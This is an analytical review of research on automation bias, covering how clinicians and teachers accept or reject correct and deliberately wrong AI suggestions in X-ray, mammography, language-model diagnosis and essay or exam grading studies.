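This division depends on how the radiologists behaved. CheXpert did better than radiologists with AI help when it gave a condition a very low probability, while unaided radiologists did better when its prediction was uncertain. If radiologists made ideal use of the AI's output, most cases that needed a radiologist would instead go to one who could see it. Training radiologists to allow for the evidence their own readings share with the AI's could therefore overturn the recommendation.

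The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several, and it assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. But radiologists who knew that the AI had kept the easy cases and left them only the doubtful ones might become more suspicious of every case.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

CheXpert's errors were real, so the radiologists saw them only as often as the model made them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

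| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for more tests.

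The gaps in the table combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right alone, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40, but a different starting point would change that split.

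*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The radiologists had just seen the system get ten out of ten mammograms right, so they had good reason to trust it and little reason to expect that 30% of its later suggestions would be wrong. At that error rate, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right and the very experienced ones about 71%. If they had relied on the suggestions to the same extent but only 5% had been wrong, the figures would have been 77% and 80%.

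### How much experience protects readers

Wrong AI suggestions also swayed experienced readers less in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

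Unlike the mammography experiment, this study included unaided readings, but 30 readings per group is very few. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar tendency among pathologists. On a scale of reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), average reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up through four categories of experience, a difference of 0.18 between those with less than five years in the field and those with more than 15.

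Relying less on the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may also neglect accurate suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of the CheXpert data, in which neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted whether they would benefit from it.

Confidence is also a poor guide. The pathologists were more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), and they relied on it more in the readings they felt surer about. It is unclear whether confidence led to reliance or the reverse, because people may feel confident simply because their answer matches the AI's.

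### When the AI marks nothing

The errors deliberately inserted in the aneurysm study were false alarms. When a program fails to mark a cancer, the person reading the image may miss it too. This omission error is potentially more dangerous than a false alarm because no mark prompts the reader to look again.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial program that outlines suspicious regions and scores them. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit had missed. Readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

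Long experience did not prevent this drop. However, readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases in which Lunit had marked something. They correctly cleared a median of 21% without the AI and 39% with it, so the false marks seem to have made them less suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which Lunit gave three regions scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it. One possible reason for the improvement is that a low score beside a mark reassures readers more than the mark alarms them.

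The readers may simply have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Nobody read the cases a second time without the AI, so the study cannot separate this from the effect of Lunit's marks.

Eye-tracking gives the first explanation a little support. Readers looking at the cancers that Lunit had missed fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Pesapane concludes that the AI led readers to miss cancers by narrowing their visual search. But a 6% difference in fixation rate is a weak explanation for a drop of 32 percentage points in the cancers they found.

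*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) describes a similar study with better results for the AI. With AI support, radiologists were more accurate, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and that the AI improved a combined measure of their accuracy by 4% without changing how many cancers they caught or how long they took.

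The two studies are compatible. An AI's marks draw the eye away from the rest of the image, which helps if the cancer is in a marked region and harms if it is not. The researchers chose the cases in the British test set so that Lunit had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The number of patients harmed in practice depends on how often a program misses cancers that its users would otherwise have caught.

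### Results from screening programmes

Only studies of real screening can show how the gains and losses balance. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara, a program that tags some examinations as normal. If a radiologist finds nothing on an image that Vara rates as highly suspicious, the program shows an alert and marks the region.

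Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI system Vara and 5.7 when neither did, after adjustment for differences between the two groups of women. They did not call back more women with Vara. The study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of Vara's 2,233 alerts, and these cases led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, so they do not appear to have followed the alerts blindly. It is hard to judge whether they rejected too many, because a woman whose alert was dismissed would usually go home without further tests, and any cancer would be found only later. Courts have a similar problem, since they learn about reoffending only among the people they release.

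The "normal" tag might cause the opposite problem. Doctors confirmed 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. In the control group, Vara assessed the images but the radiologists did not see its results, and doctors confirmed 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that would have been tagged. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers, 16 more than doctors confirmed. The difference could be due to omission errors by radiologists whom the tag reassured, to chance, or to radiologists choosing when to use the program. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss all 16, that is far fewer than the 204 cancers found after an alert, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those anyway.

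*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's randomized MASAI trial. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing. If relying on AI had made radiologists miss many cancers, interval cancers should have risen. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* treats this as a reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

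The MASAI trial tested a screening procedure in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The trial is good evidence that this procedure is at least as safe as having two radiologists read every mammogram. Because it tested the procedure as a whole, it does not isolate how the AI's marks affect the judgment of the radiologist who sees them.

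### Rejecting the AI when it is right

Some British studies have used AI as one of the two readers and had a human settle disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled 8,732 disagreements from a group of 50,000 women whose later health was known. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women who later developed an interval cancer or had cancer found at the next screening.

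AI can add most by detecting cancers that human readers miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system detected 25% of interval cancers when researchers ran it on old mammograms. But readers usually find the cancers they missed hard to see even when a program points to them, so a correct alert can look just like a false one to the person who has to decide.

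Readers may also be more critical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few of the AI's correct findings. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

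### How readers can trust the AI too much and too little

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is a standard example of automation bias, but it also shows automation neglect. The suggested category was right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced group scored about 62% and the moderately experienced group about 64%. They followed most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected around a fifth of the correct ones.

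Both errors can come from giving every suggestion roughly the same weight. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate. On one slide, the true figure is 20%, which the AI correctly suggests, but the pathologist's own estimate is 40%. The final answer is 32%, which is 12 points too high because the pathologist made too little use of a good suggestion. On the next slide, the pathologist correctly estimates 20% but the AI suggests 40%. The final answer is 28%, which is 8 points too high because the pathologist gave weight to a bad suggestion. A higher weight would improve the first answer and worsen the second.

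A radiologist can give the AI's output too little weight in general and still overlook that it is partly based on evidence they have already considered. Such a radiologist changes their assessment too little when the AI detects something new and too much when it only repeats what they already knew.

The design of a study affects whether researchers see mostly over-reliance on the AI or mostly neglect of its correct outputs. When researchers plant errors in the AI's output, they see mostly over-reliance, because readers can fail only by accepting a wrong output. When they compare assisted readers with an accurate AI working alone, they see mostly neglect, because every correct output that readers reject lowers their score.

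Readers' ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones seems to depend partly on knowing the limits of their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which the radiologists who gained most from AI help were those with the most realistic view of their accuracy without it.

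## Written AI diagnoses and patient classifications

An AI that reads images usually gives a number, a category or a mark on the picture. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write out a diagnosis, the findings that support it, alternatives and the next tests to order. This written advice gives physicians no number to move toward, so researchers compare how often physicians are right after correct advice, wrong advice or no advice.

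### How text can anchor a diagnosis

Mussweiler and Strack propose that anchors work by bringing supporting evidence to mind. If so, a written diagnosis could be an especially strong anchor, because it already includes selected evidence that supports it.

A written AI diagnosis can also change which evidence a physician collects. Suppose a chatbot reads a note about a patient with chest pain and suggests acid reflux. The physician may then ask whether the pain follows meals, but not whether it comes on when climbing stairs, which would point to the heart. The patient's record could therefore lack evidence against reflux, whereas a wrong percentage shown beside an X-ray does not change the X-ray itself.

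Some products also suggest questions for the clinician to ask. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that uses GPT-4o to follow a consultation. It shows a changing list of diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. Because the list depends on the conversation, a wrong early suggestion could prompt questions whose answers seem to confirm it.

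The format of the text may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 correct | Gain over radiologists without AI (points) | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
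|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering diagnoses it omits. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the list's mistakes may have been ones that radiologists often make unaided. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists also accepted its correct diagnoses as readily when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%), so it is doubtful that they used the reasoning to check the answer.

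Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and especially when they saw a written explanation first. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text causes more automation bias than other kinds of output, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

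### The Lahore trial of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that measured the effect of wrong written advice. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

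Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the recommendations as GPT-4o wrote them. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for the next steps they proposed. The graders did not know which group a physician was in.

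| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the rest never looked at it, the errors could not have affected them, and the average loss among those who did look was closer to 20 points. The training did not prevent this loss. The Lahore team has since tested accuracy cues and traffic-light colours as remedies.

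The trial shows what happens when wrong advice replaces correct advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the drop in performance reflects both the loss of correct advice and the harm done by the errors.

### The break-even error rate

A rough calculation can estimate how often the advice would have to be wrong before the average physician did better without it. Errors in half of the cases lowered the score by 14 points. If they affected only those cases, each wrong recommendation cost 28 points on average. At an error rate of e, physicians with the tool would score 84.9 − 28e. If they would score B without it, they break even when

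e = (84.9 − B) / 28

The Lahore trial does not supply B, so the answer depends on an assumption.

| Assumed score without AI | Gain from correct advice (points) | Loss from wrong advice (points) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.9 | 3.1 | 89% |
| 70% | 14.9 | 13.1 | 53% |
| 74% | 10.9 | 17.1 | 39% |
| 80% | 4.9 | 23.1 | 18% |

Two other trials offer possible baselines. In a companion trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. The formula gives 56.9% for a tool that is always wrong, so a baseline of 42.6% would imply that even such a tool helps. That is implausible, and the Lahore control group scored 84.9%, well above 71.4%, which suggests that the cases or the physicians differed.

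The 74% in the table is the median score of physicians working without GPT-4 in an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76%. With the 74% baseline, the tool would do more harm than good if it was wrong in more than about 40% of cases. Given the uncertainty in the 14-point drop, that threshold could be anywhere from 28% to 66%.

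This calculation gives equal weight to a point gained and a point lost. If a loss mattered three times as much, perhaps because a missed heart attack outweighs several better-argued diagnoses, the 39% would fall to 18%. The Lahore errors were also deliberate. A model's natural errors may do less harm if they occur in cases the physician would have got wrong anyway, or more if they are harder to spot.

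### Trials that measured physicians without AI

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the response of CORA, a system that uses the Llama-4 Scout model and cites passages from medical texts, and could then change their own answer. Their unaided answers serve as the baseline, so the trial does not need one from another source.

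Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 correct ones. The detailed counts imply that CORA was wrong in only 17 of those 23 cases, so only those 17 were harmful switches in the strict sense. Physicians therefore made a harmful switch in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they had been wrong and it was right.

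CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. Its correct advice fixed a wrong answer 17.1% of the time, and its wrong advice spoiled a right answer 18.5% of the time. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if CORA had an error rate of about 48%, but its error rate was 12.5%. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections may have come simply from thinking again.

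The citations strongly affected how physicians responded to wrong advice. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease but did not establish the answer. If every wrong answer had come with a citation that seemed convincing, and physicians had responded the same way, the break-even error rate would have been about 33%.

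The counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation convincing because they had already accepted the answer.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found that harm was much rarer with GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list up to three diagnoses. Their lists included the correct one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. When participants were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only about half of their answers (85 of 178).

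Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 was probably right in many of those 69 cases, so far fewer than 69 answers would have been exposed to a wrong suggestion. Participants who had three spaces for diagnoses could also add GPT-5's without dropping their own. The AI group's first answers were correct only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The AI group may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming, so the 20-percentage-point difference between the groups is a better measure of the benefit than the AI group's 32-point improvement on its own first answers.

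Counting how often doctors agree with wrong AI advice can exaggerate its influence, as Cusacovich and colleagues' study shows. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, with or without a GPT-4o assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 57% of consultations. But doctors who could not see it made the same mistake in 40%, because the case misled them as well. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range from −3 to 37, so it is uncertain how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

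The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 36% of the consultations where doctors could see it. Even so, the share of consultations in which doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The rise in correct first choices, from 47.8% to 57.0%, was not statistically significant.

The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest cases (by 44 points) and to do harm in the easiest (by 8 points). But the researchers sorted the cases by how well unassisted doctors did on them, so some would have counted as easy partly because those doctors were lucky, and others as hard partly because they were unlucky. This makes the assistant look worse than it is in easy cases and better than it is in hard ones. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

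### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Physicians in these trials did not learn whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover how reliable the AI was. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that chance in two online experiments. An AI had supposedly classified 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

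The classification had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
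|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

On average, the physicians did not learn to disregard the labels. In the first experiment, each physician treated about ten fewer patients among the 30 labelled less sensitive than among the 30 labelled highly sensitive. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries per physician.

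The labels also shaped the evidence the physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 patients with the favourable label and saw about 16 recover, but treated only 11 with the unfavourable label and saw about 8 recover. Anyone who counted recoveries after treatment would have thought the AI was right. To discover that the drug was useless, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients, but the average physician left only six or seven patients with the favourable label untreated.

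In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the patients labelled less sensitive also rated the drug as more effective for those patients. That fits this explanation, although physicians who already believed in the drug may have used it more.

The AI caused only part of the error. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the physicians rated the useless drug 47.2 even for patients who supposedly responded poorly. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

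The physicians could reasonably trust the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients and had no information about the AI's accuracy. Sixty patients may also be too few to overturn a strong belief that a medical system works. But in the first experiment, the physicians' views of the AI's reliability did not significantly predict how they used the drug, so trust in the system does not fully explain the result.

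### Written advice in working clinics

Studies with real patients have found smaller effects than experiments with written cases. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patient visits at two Nigerian clinics. The 21 community health workers in the study drafted a care plan for each visit, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined every patient and provided the actual treatment.

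The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of the plans and their diagnoses in 41%. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but picked the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. They had been taught that the feedback might be flawed and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, although academic physicians who read only the notes preferred them. Text from a language model may therefore improve the record of a decision more than the decision itself.

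A similar contrast appears in Kenya, where the clinic network Penda Health uses AI Consult, a language-model tool that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits, and its reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial with 9,691 patients, also found better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

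Clinicians do not necessarily copy what a language model writes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by physicians who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician could still adopt a suggested diagnosis and describe it in their own words.

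In the Kenyan trial, clinicians more often neglected good advice than followed bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 634 of those it had rated the advice as safe.

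## Suggested marks for student work

A typical marking program compares a student's answer with a rubric (the criteria for each mark), then shows the teacher a provisional score and comments, which the teacher can accept, change or delete. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built one such tool, FeedbackWriter, for teaching assistants on a university economics course. Its screen, pictured in the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, shows the essay with highlighted passages and suggested feedback beside it. The teaching assistants can also adjust the program's rubric judgments. The system in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) adds a confidence level and an explanation to each score.

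Teachers often treat these scores as a first pass. One engineering teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compares AI grading tools to a new teaching assistant and says, "I still review and make final grading decisions."

AI marks are often close to a human's, but they can be too high or too low on average. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent's marks for handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with a human's and were 0.68 marks higher on average. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares three models with university instructors. On average, DeepSeek-V3.2's marks were 0.55 points lower than the instructors', Qwen-flash's were 1.28 points higher, and Gemini's were almost the same. DeepSeek's marks were too low for software architecture but slightly too high for a programming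 framework, so a teacher could not correct them by adding the same amount to each.

The Claude Code study recommends that a human review every grade, mainly to protect students near a grade boundary. The review protects them only if the reviewer notices an error of a mark or two after seeing the AI's total.

### A wrong mark of 5 out of 10

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, with about 20 years' experience on average, would correct a much larger error. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, a list of which of its five parts were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half of the teachers that the mark came from an AI grading system and the rest that it came from a colleague.

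The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for the work some teachers saw, which had four correct parts and deserved 8, and too lenient for the work others saw, which had one correct part and deserved 2. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

| Suggested mark | Source on the label | Average distance left from the fair mark | Share of the 3-point error corrected |
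|---|---|---|---|
| 5, fair mark 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| 5, fair mark 8 | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| 5, fair mark 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| 5, fair mark 2 | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the averages and shows the least that teachers can have moved on average. It is a minimum because a teacher who awarded 10 for work worth 8 had moved well past the fair mark but still counted as 2 points away from it in the average.

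When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers left 0.30 points (22%) more error in place under the AI label than when the mark came from a colleague, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.50 points. This estimate is adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Both differences are much smaller than the 1.4 points of error that teachers left in place even when the mark came from a colleague.

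When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The plausible range runs from 0.63 points less distance under the AI label to 0.41 points more, so this result alone does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both scenarios together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. The experiment's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes only the comparison between human and AI graders, with 600 participants. It does not mention separate tests for harsh and lenient marks, which is a reason to replicate the experiment.

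Teachers corrected a harsh mark less if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. This does not mean that they accepted harsh AI marks and rejected lenient ones. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism led teachers to "fully close the gap" when the AI was too lenient, but their averages show 1.81 points remaining, more than the 1.58 left after a harsh AI mark.

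The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, and the researchers advise caution about the differences.

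### Did harshness look like competence?

After marking, the teachers rated the original grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Megalokonomou attributes the results to people reading strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. In the researchers' analysis, ratings of ability account for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and ratings of responsibility for 47%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because they come from separate calculations and overlap.

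Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, which fits this explanation poorly. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that Megalokonomou found the contrast between these ratings and the teachers' behaviour the most surprising result.

It is also a problem for the 73%, which depends on the product of two quantities: how much the AI label changed the rating of ability, and how that rating was related to the distance left uncorrected. If the label lowered the rating, the product can be positive only if teachers who rated the grader higher corrected the mark more. If teachers were deferring to a grader who seemed competent, they would correct it less.

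Teachers' opinion of the AI was also about the same whether its mark was harsh or lenient, but their opinion of the colleague was lower when the colleague had been harsh. So part of the effect may come from teachers' readiness to correct a colleague who had treated a student unfairly, rather than from special deference to the AI. A group that saw the 5 without a source would have helped to separate these explanations. Teachers gave their ratings after marking, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

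### No group marked the work without a suggestion

Every teacher in the experiment saw the suggested mark of 5 before marking. They had first marked one exercise without a suggestion, but that was a different piece of work, used to measure how lenient each teacher was. The experiment can therefore identify the effect of the label, but not the full effect of the suggested mark.

The study kept the suggested mark at 5 and varied the work, whereas an anchoring experiment would vary the suggested mark for the same work. If teachers would have given exactly 8 and 2 without a suggestion, the suggestion moved their marks roughly halfway to 5, or a little further. But some might have given 4 for work worth 2 anyway, to reward effort or avoid discouraging the student. Teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when marking.

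Goulas and colleagues state that teachers "anchor strongly" on the suggestion, and cite clusters of marks at "the benchmark grade" as evidence. But elsewhere in the paper the benchmark is the fair mark, so a cluster there would mean that many teachers had completely corrected the error in the suggestion.

Two further registered trials include the missing control group, which sees no AI suggestion, but neither has posted results. One of them, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and show them no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks would be wrong, so the trial could measure how often teachers accept good suggestions and how often they reject bad ones.

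The other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), planned to give 3,000 teachers a real student's handwritten answers. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. Comparing the fair and harsh assistants would come close to the classic design with a high and a low anchor. The researchers also planned to vary the student's name, to see whether AI help reduces or increases bias between students.

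The published experiment is also limited because its conditions differed from real marking. Its teachers could work out the right mark from the list of correct parts, which teachers rarely have when marking real work, so those who left the error in place had the information to fix it. They also had little at stake compared with real marking, since the survey took about seven minutes, concerned a fictitious case and earned a charity €0.50.

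### Essays with no agreed mark

A mark can be checked against an answer key if one settles it, but essays have no such key, and experienced markers who follow the same rubric often disagree about them. Even mathematics marks can be only partly checkable when markers must give credit for working. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers using the same rubric gave identical scores on about 45% of 171 quiz answers.

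It is hard to say when a grader should have rejected an AI's mark. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that agreement between AI and human marks varies widely from study to study. Low agreement may mean that the AI is wrong, but a second human might have disagreed with the first just as often.

The most informative field experiment on essays comes from recruitment rather than school. For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a Ghanaian charity that hires graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and trained evaluators grade each from 1 to 5. For a random set of applications, the evaluators recorded a grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one.

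Two evaluators working independently agreed on 44% of essays. An evaluator's first grade matched GPT-4's on 36%, and seeing GPT-4's grade raised this to about 48%. Evaluators changed their grade in 28.5% of the cases where they had disagreed with GPT-4, usually by about one point. They changed only ten grades that already matched GPT-4's, so a second chance to grade does not alone explain the revisions.

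Evaluators revised 62% of their grades when GPT-4's suggestion was harsher than their own grade, but only 23% when it was more lenient. Combining these rates with the average size of the revisions and disagreements gives a weight of advice of roughly 0.6 for harsher suggestions and 0.2 for more lenient ones.

This looks like a preference for strictness, but could also be a sensible response to a generous grader. GPT-4's grades were 0.71 points higher than the evaluators' on average. An evaluator who has noticed this would expect a suggestion about 0.7 points above their own grade. A suggestion one point above their own grade is then only 0.3 points higher than expected, while a suggestion one point below is 1.7 points lower. Measured from the expected grade, the two weights are almost equal, at about 0.35 and 0.39.

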